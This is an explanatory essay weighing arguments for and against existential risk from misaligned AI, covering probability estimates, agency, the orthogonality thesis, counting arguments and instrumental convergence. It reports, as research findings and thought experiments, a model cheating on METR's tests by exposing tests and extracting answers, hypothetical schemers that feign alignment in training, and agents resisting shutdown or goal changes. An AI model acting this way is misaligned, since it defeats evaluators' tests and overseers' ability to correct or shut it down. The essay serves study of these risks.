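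The premise about trillion-dollar damage also depends on whether a misaligned system would choose to seek power. It might calculate that a bid for power would probably fail and decide that it was better off cooperating. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report somewhat neglected such trade-offs. In the report, he warned that using few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can conceal how many things must go wrong. He thought a longer version might be valuable but did not attempt one.

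One way to look for a bias is to multiply each person's probabilities for the premises and compare the product with their direct estimate of the overall risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave figures that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. One superforecaster's six figures multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. These two may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover, or may have understood the questions differently. In most other cases the two numbers were close, but that is weak evidence against a bias, because many people may have multiplied their figures to get their overall estimate.

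I would therefore not correct every such estimate upwards, as Soares's objection might suggest.

A direct estimate of the risk avoids multiplying the probabilities of the premises, but it doesn't show which assumptions produced it. When someone's direct estimate differs widely from the product, it makes sense to find out which premise they don't really believe, or which other route to catastrophe they have in mind.

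### Four barriers instead of six premises

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then ask how humanity might survive. Any survival story has to make one of the premises false, and they find four main ways for this to happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
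- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail.

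Cappelen and colleagues see difficulties with every layer. Recent progress and investment count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each stand to gain from continuing, although a serious accident might scare them into agreeing. Alignment requires only that machines have no reason to destroy people, but even indifferent machines might compete with humans for resources. Oversight depends on human supervisors and shutdown switches, which sometimes fail. If oversight did work, its success might encourage developers to build something more powerful.

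The arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's. The risk is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 90% it is about 66%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. So a pessimist and an optimist who differ by a factor of nine on each layer differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction.

People needn't give every layer the same chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who puts most hope in alignment and gives the four layers, in the order above, chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22%. For someone who hopes mainly for a ban and gives the layers 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the risk is about 48%.

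Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that anyone who puts it lower needs a good deal of confidence in particular survival stories. For example, if there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, there is still a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Alignment and oversight together would have to succeed in more than 75% of those cases to keep the total risk below 5%.

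That standard is demanding but not absurd. Carlsmith's original figures imply that humanity has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe once the systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. The superforecasters were even more confident. The calculation is useful because optimists have to explain their confidence in response, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

The change of framing also doesn't remove the problem of counting stages. With a 50% chance of failure at each barrier, two barriers leave a 25% risk, four leave 6% and six leave less than 2%. The result depends on how finely someone divides the ways to survive, even though 50% sounds neutral. Cappelen and colleagues allow that there could be another category for other survival stories, which would lower the risk again.

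Their results are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's. They count near-extinction as destruction, along with the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI governs and leaves people much freedom in their private lives. More importantly, they look ahead a few thousand years, while he stops at 2070. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand, if each year's risk is independent of the others. Someone could therefore accept both Carlsmith's original 5% and the pessimist's 66% without contradiction.

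## Will advanced AI systems be agents with long-term goals?

Carlsmith's estimate covers only systems that plan. Ngo's second premise is stricter, since it requires autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Companies already sell products they call agents, but the word has several meanings, so these products may not satisfy Ngo's premise.

### Three things called agency

Some people call a system an agent if it carries out a task over many steps. A program that collects a company's invoices, checks them against its purchase orders and pays them meets this definition, even if it follows a fixed list of steps and fails when a supplier changes its invoice format.

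Others mean that a system pursues an outcome flexibly. Such a system chooses steps that will get the bills paid, so when the form changes, it works out the new layout or writes to the supplier.

In the strictest sense, an agent is a system that holds one lasting goal across all situations and judges everything it does by that distant outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) defines goal-directedness roughly as persistently pursuing a goal, which could mean for an afternoon or a century.

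The second species argument requires AI systems that pursue goals flexibly, because a system that can only follow a list won't get past people trying to stop it. It also requires those systems to have goals that lasting control would help achieve. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to improve her chess. Similarly, an agent that cares only about this week's invoices has little use for permanent control of the banks.

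The argument does not require an AI system to have the same goal in all situations. An agent with a ten-year project could have reason to resist its overseers for ten years, even if copies of it did unrelated work elsewhere. But much of the theory behind the premise is about agents with one consistent goal, so it matters whether real systems will resemble them.

### Why developers might produce agents

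Agents save people the work of planning. A system that isn't an agent may do almost the same thinking, as Grace notes, but a person has to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and ask for each piece. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. OpenAI sells such agents and has an interest in making them look valuable, but it is also paying for much of this use itself.

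Training may also produce agency that nobody specifically asked for. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a system that gives up at the first obstacle scores lower than one that finds a way round it. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the prompts can also affect how often models cheat.

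This looks like flexible pursuit of a high score, but it is not evidence of a goal that outlasts the test. The reward also ends with the task, so this kind of training directly encourages only goals that last about as long as the task. Developers could encourage longer-term goals by training systems on work that takes months, such as running a business, and they would have commercial reasons to do so.

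### The money pump

Coherence arguments offer a more theoretical reason to expect lasting goals. Their proponents claim that anyone can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will therefore make its preferences consistent.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it likes. It starts with C. A trader offers it B, then A, then C, and it pays £1 each time because it prefers each offer to what it holds. It now has C again and is £3 poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost £300. An agent that consistently ranked A above B and B above C would have paid £2 to get A and then stopped.

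The mathematicians' version of this idea is more general. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if it finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
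- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

Such an agent chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the agent prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C, because the average utility of that gamble is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6.

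An intelligent system will not necessarily notice its losses, repair its preferences and end up maximising one thing for ever. One reason is that the money pump works only if somebody offers the right trades and the agent keeps accepting them. An agent that remembered starting with C could refuse the third swap and keep its cyclic preferences.

An agent can also leave some options unranked without losing anything. For example, it might have no preference between a safe design and a cheap one, yet not consider them equally good. A trader might persuade it to swap the safe design for the cheap one, and then the cheap one for a slightly worse version of the safe one. The agent can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Petersen on a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from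 money pumps, and concludes that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. It also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like a maximiser can have substantial drawbacks and only limited benefits.

An agent may try to make its preferences consistent and fail. Grace describes one that prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas and oranges equally good, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and gives them the same value as pears. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so a trader can still get it to swap fruit in a circle. She suspects that such repairs succeed more often than they fail, but isn't sure.

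The largest gap is that the argument leaves open what the goal would be. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that any behaviour can trivially be described as maximising expected utility if we assign utilities to whole histories of actions. For example, if we assign 1 to exactly what a washing machine did this morning and 0 to everything else it might have done, the washing machine maximised utility. A perfectly consistent agent can also care only about the next ten minutes.

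The money pump does give people a reason to correct some inconsistencies. If a trading system kept paying for circular swaps, its owners would repair or replace it. But that only pushes the system to trade consistently, not to adopt a goal for the next century. *Absolutist AI* (2023) adds that coherence arguments assume training that rewards only outcomes, whereas developers could also train a system to respect absolute prohibitions.

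### How much agency is useful?

Grace accepts that a true utility maximiser would be alarming, since it would have a reason to control anything that affected its goal, but she doubts that useful systems have to be much like one. Exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can manage, so everything that has goals, including people, falls short of it. She calls such things "pseudo-agents" and imagines a range of them, starting with a thermostat and then a better one that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

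Her mildest example is a robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house quite reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier or rewrite itself to care more about tidiness.

Ngo told Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that a system can memorise rules of thumb for a narrow job, but needs something more to act over long periods or in many kinds of environment. A rule for every hallway, for example, will not help a system run a building project when the ground floods, a supplier goes bankrupt and the council changes its mind.

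Grace better illustrates this kind of work by imagining AI systems that behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". They plan and forecast flexibly, but don't take extreme measures such as inventing nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers had a different pattern of behaviour in mind. Human managers mostly behave this way, but it is unclear whether a much more capable system would too.

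Grace also argues that commercial incentives could limit how much agency AI systems have. If maximisers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to avoid them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. The most profitable amount of agency would then be well short of the maximum. This is persuasive when customers suffer the damage themselves, but Grace concedes that when other people suffer it, companies will probably build more agency than is good for society. Nobody knows how much agency would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so it is hard to say whether the profitable amount is safe.

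### Services, guardrails and a "Scientist AI"

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted that very capable AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he pictured a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might design a circuit, while another tests it. Some services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system having goals of its own. A city could ask a planning service for five transport plans and choose one, and the service would have no goal that depended on which plan the city chose.

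Ngo also replies to this in his interview. Developers get good results by training a whole system at once, so that its parts adapt to one another, and he expects this to be more efficient than getting many separate systems to work together. Somebody also has to coordinate the services, and a company that automates the coordinator has built an agent. OpenAI's recent figures don't fully match either view. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. People still do much of the coordinating, as Drexler expected, but coding agents attempt many kinds of jobs.

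In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun outlined an agent that plans its actions to satisfy objectives, some of which engineers hard-wire. He doesn't expect such an agent to have a drive for self-preservation unless someone builds one in.

Stuart Russell replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that flexibly pursues the coffee, and understands what its off switch does, has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. I think Russell is right, but that reason lasts only until the robot delivers the coffee. It would be much more worrying in a robot whose goal had no end point. LeCun proposes adding objectives that act as guardrails, which will work only if engineers can make a system reliably keep them.

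Yoshua Bengio agrees with Russell about the danger and would rather not build such agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a vaccine will work, it would estimate the probability and have no preference about the outcome. It could also estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block the action if the chance was too high.

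But a user could ask the Scientist AI which action would most probably make her rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same, and the program and the AI together would be an agent. Bengio's design might keep goals out of one system, but it can't stop other companies from selling agents. Using it as a check on agents is more promising because that doesn't depend on everyone giving them up.

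### What METR's measurements show

METR measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which, on this curve, the model has a 50% chance of success.

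METR (2026) published the figures below in January, except the last, which Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations after January.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
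| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought that guess was much too conservative.

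The later numbers are rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview measured about 16 hours in May. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and does not show that a model is reliable. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours.

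Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, twice the share in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that the horizon for work inside the company at 80% success is about 16 minutes, even after a correction in the agents' favour, which is 33 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. Part of the gap may arise because the people METR timed were much slower on some tasks than an expert would be. Closing the gap would take only about five doublings, but Naam finds that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

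*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

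Despite these limits, there is now little doubt that companies can build and sell agents that carry out long tasks and get around some obstacles. Critics who expected AI to remain a set of passive tools were wrong about that. Whether the agents have lasting goals is a separate question. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR says explicitly that it isn't how long an agent can act by itself. A model might finish a month's work and have no preference about what happens afterwards. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult, long tasks in September, but its summary did not include an assessment of the model's alignment. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be a model that pursued the same unrequested aim across unrelated jobs, even when doing so didn't help it with the job at hand.

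## Would their goals conflict with human interests?

An agent with a lasting goal is dangerous only if that goal conflicts with what people want. Few people would object to a system that spent a century eradicating malaria by means they approved of. Ngo's third premise is that the goals of advanced AIs will conflict with human ones. The usual defence starts from a claim about which goals are possible.

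### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant chemist can use this skill to develop a vaccine or a nerve gas.

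He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be wise enough not to. But the thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom explains in a footnote that his claim is about logical possibility, and a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a "switcheroo" in which people defend the modest claim that hostile goals are possible and then reason as if they were probable. This criticism is fair against anyone who relies on the thesis alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more carefully, to show only that a very capable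 system won't necessarily care about people.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence can't be separated from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is plausible for animals, but a language model did not evolve and has no body to feed. And even if every intelligence comes with some values, they may not be good for humans.

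### Two kinds of intelligence?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk. They reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

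The first premise requires general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. Chess programs threaten nobody because they can't think about anything beyond the game, such as electricity supplies or their opponents' psychology. The second premise requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can also reflect on the goal itself. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can think broadly enough to see that killing everyone would help it win at Go couldn't also see that some things matter more than Go.

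The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could ask this question but would need a standard by which to answer it. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it is deciding, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. It will usually keep the goal it has. It might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but only because switching would save paperclips. Häggström therefore sees no need for a second kind of intelligence. The AI could understand that killing people causes suffering without caring about it.

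He admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Even then, humanity might not be safe, because if morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

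Häggström's reply works well for an agent with one explicit final goal, but less well for a system with several half-formed aims, which might revise some of them on reflection, as people do. Reflection could improve the system's aims, or it could lead a helpful system to decide that other things matter more than helping. Which is more likely depends on the aims that training gives it.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

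Training adjusts a system's internal settings until its behaviour earns a high reward. This can go wrong in two ways.

One reason an AI's goals might conflict with human interests is that developers reward the wrong thing. They can't measure everything they care about, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

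The other is that the system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Several goals can lead to the same behaviour in every situation that comes up in training, and so earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys, so an agent that valued keys for their own sake would also score well. When the researchers put the agent in places with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests.

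Developers may not notice such errors, because they can't easily read a system's goals from its internal settings and, as Hendrycks suggested, the system might hide them.

Thorstad accepts that both errors happen but doubts they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Many of the known examples involve very simple agents, and he expects systems that learn from a wider range of situations to make fewer such mistakes. In a story of Russell's, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

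He draws here on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that agents built on language models are easier to direct than earlier kinds. An owner can state the agent's goal in English, and the model interprets the words much as a person would, so nobody has to reduce "cure cancer" to a score. The agent may also write its plans in English, which lets people read them and intervene.

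This largely solves the problem of a machine that doesn't understand what people mean. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it, and a model's answer to a question about tumours is weak evidence of what it would do in a laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, though it could presumably have explained why that was wrong. The argument was also stronger in 2023, when language models had learned mainly from text. Developers now also reward models for succeeding at long tasks, which brings back the risks of a bad proxy and a misgeneralised goal.

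### Evolution as a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to their critics' summary in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that AIs trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones. They also argue that once these AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

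The book supports this with an analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection resembles a training process that rewards only leaving descendants, yet it did not produce people who want descendants above all else. It gave people desires that led to descendants in their ancestors' environment, such as a taste for sugar and an interest in sex. When people became clever enough to change that environment, they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Similarly, an AI might acquire desires that lead to high rewards in training, and later find ways to satisfy them that its developers would hate.

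The argument applies even if developers are careful. Natural selection consistently favored only genetic fitness for a very long time, and people still ended up wanting other things.

Critics reply that training steers a system far more directly than evolution steered humans. Natural selection changes genes, which influence how a brain grows and what it finds pleasant. People then acquire most of their knowledge and many of their wants during their lives, and their children don't inherit the resulting changes to the brain. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the settings that produce an AI's behaviour. Developers can also test a model in situations that haven't arisen yet and retrain it if it responds badly, whereas natural selection couldn't test how people would respond to contraceptives before they were invented. The AI researcher Nora Belrose goes further and expects future AIs to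 be much more aligned than humans, because people will have "dramatically more control" over them than over one another.

These differences make evolution a poor guide to how far training will miss its target, but they don't rule out the kind of failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Developers can correct only the behaviour they see, and they can't safely test what a system would do if it really could take control. They can simulate that situation, but a very capable system might recognise the simulation.

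*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a response to the critics, attributes the variety of arguments for doom to the field's youth and doesn't treat it as strong evidence against the risk. It still expresses caution about high probabilities because the arguments differ so much. That caution seems right, since the book's title expresses near certainty, while the analogy with evolution, like the one with gorillas, rests on a single case.

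### Counting goals

According to the online resources for the book, an AI may not want what its developers trained it to want "because there are many ways to perform well in training". This is close to what critics call the counting argument. The number of possible goals is vast, and only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival. Unless training selects strongly for that fraction, an AI will probably end up with a bad goal.

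In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discussed a narrower version of the argument, about "schemers", systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. A system with almost any long-term goal might scheme and so earn high rewards, while a system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn the same rewards. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

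Belrose and Quintin Pope replied on the AI Optimists blog with a parody. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of rules that give the right answers to those 992 sums has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give nonsense for the other pairs. Networks do learn to add, even though we would expect them to fail on sums they hadn't seen if we simply counted rules.

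Networks that fail in this way do exist. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, ordinary training produced a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly. It avoided very similar networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

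- If we choose its two ends at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The question has no answer until we know how someone chooses the line. Similarly, we can't say how likely a "random" AI is to have a good goal without knowing how training determines its goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

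Evan Hubinger and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that the parody counts rules when it should count the internal settings of a network, because training searches among settings, and many different settings can produce the same rule. Imagine a network with only 20 on-off switches. A simple rule that depends on 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, settings produce it. A complicated rule that depends on 15 switches leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings produce it. Addition is much simpler than a list of 992 correct answers followed by nonsense, so if we count settings, we should expect the network to learn to add, as it does.

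Training won't necessarily find good goals. Byrnes points out that the simplest goals may be terrible ones. More importantly, a system that understands it is in training could behave perfectly with almost any goal, because the best way to serve that goal is to give the right answers and wait. Good results in training would then provide very little evidence about the system's goals.

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay defends the optimists with another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. An agent played a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those exceptions, but the agent learned the one people wanted.

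That is encouraging evidence about agents that can't scheme. Byrnes agrees that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out scheming. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether training will produce systems that understand their situation and deceive people about their goals, a question that experiments can partly answer.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are definite, countable things. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots that usually turn out to be flies. They answer that there is no further fact to discover, and that a frog that catches flies wherever it is likely to live is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters. This is a good answer as long as the frog's surroundings stay the same. If someone starts throwing black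 pellets, it matters a lot which description is better, and advanced AI could change its own surroundings more than any frog could.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* grants that counting provides some evidence, but compares goals with legs. Very few of the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs without much difficulty. Nobody knows how hard it is to select for AIs that don't kill people. A commenter replied that friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of counting unless someone adds very specific information. Training, however, is meant to add such information. Counting is a good reason not to expect safe goals by luck, but we can't use it to judge how well training works.

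### How close is close enough?

Training might give an AI slightly different values from the intended ones without doing much harm. Grace points out that people's values differ, and that a single person might reach different values depending on how she happened to reflect on them. Human values therefore cover a range. If an AI's values fall within that range, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one some other human controls. Grace also describes a wider range of values within which incentives keep an AI's behaviour acceptable, as they do for most people with bad intentions. She expects this wider range to be smaller for very capable AIs.

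Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, because leaving out one component could ruin everything. Without boredom, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment that repeats forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but AI systems that generate faces almost never omit it. Someone listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learned them from many examples would probably make smaller mistakes.

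The comparison with faces has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent with a goal looks for the outcome that scores best. The image that scores best with a face detector may not look like a face. Belrose and Pope give a similar example, in which a hospital's AI system generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that seems least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They argue from this that searching harder for a high score leads to silly plans, not to schemes for taking power. They may be right, but a silly plan like this one would still harm patients by denying them their operations.

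Grace makes one large exception to her optimism. If a system understands its situation and only pretends to share its developers' values, it could value almost anything. Her argument that errors in AI systems' values would be small therefore depends on those systems not engaging in the kind of deception that worries Byrnes.

Even values within the human range might be dangerous in a very powerful system. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, imagine a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree about policy today. With unlimited power, each might create a future that the other two would consider a radical loss. The same worry would apply to any human who gained such power, though Grace and Young mention that people's values might prove reasonably similar after long reflection.

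Thorstad describes two ways an AI could be misaligned enough to matter. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. An AI that is slightly too keen on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but in neither of these ways. It might be dangerous if it cared about almost nothing else and controlling people would get more tea drunk.

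## Does almost any goal give a reason to seek power?

Many researchers think power would help with almost any goal, even one as harmless as getting people to drink more green tea. This is a large part of why they expect misaligned systems to seek power.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He expected almost all of these systems to protect their goals from modification, and he also described drives to avoid harm and acquire resources.

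Imagine a system whose only goal is to catalogue as many beetles as possible over the next fifty years. If its owners switch it off, it will catalogue no more beetles. If they change its goal to cataloguing moths, it will catalogue few more beetles. With more money, it could hire more collectors. The system therefore has a reason to stay on, keep its goal and acquire money, although it doesn't fear death or enjoy wealth.

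In 2012 Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims. His list of these aims also included greater intelligence and better technology. He thought a program could have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve itself. If the program can copy itself, stopping one copy does little to hinder its goal, provided the other copies still have the beetle goal.

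*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that rational agents must preserve their goals. An agent is irrational if it has a goal but doesn't take the means to it. An agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way, and dropping the goal may be rational. The practical worry remains, because a system will usually judge a change of goal by the goal it already has, as Häggström argued.

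### Useful, or worth the cost?

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he might fail and he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

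Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up much less than a person to get money and technology. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. His answer is only partly convincing. Someone who can make a fortune in an hour gives up less than someone who needs thirty years, whatever else they would rather be doing. But an agent might object to something other than the time, such as having to break the law.

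Thorstad separates three claims that people easily run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for existential risk needs the claim that an AI would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but examples like the beetle catalogue support only the claim that power is useful.

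### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They used a standard model of an agent and its surroundings, called a Markov decision process. It has three main parts:

- states, which are the situations the agent can be in, such as positions in a maze;
- actions, which take the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance;
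- rewards, which are numbers that show how good each state is for the agent's goal.

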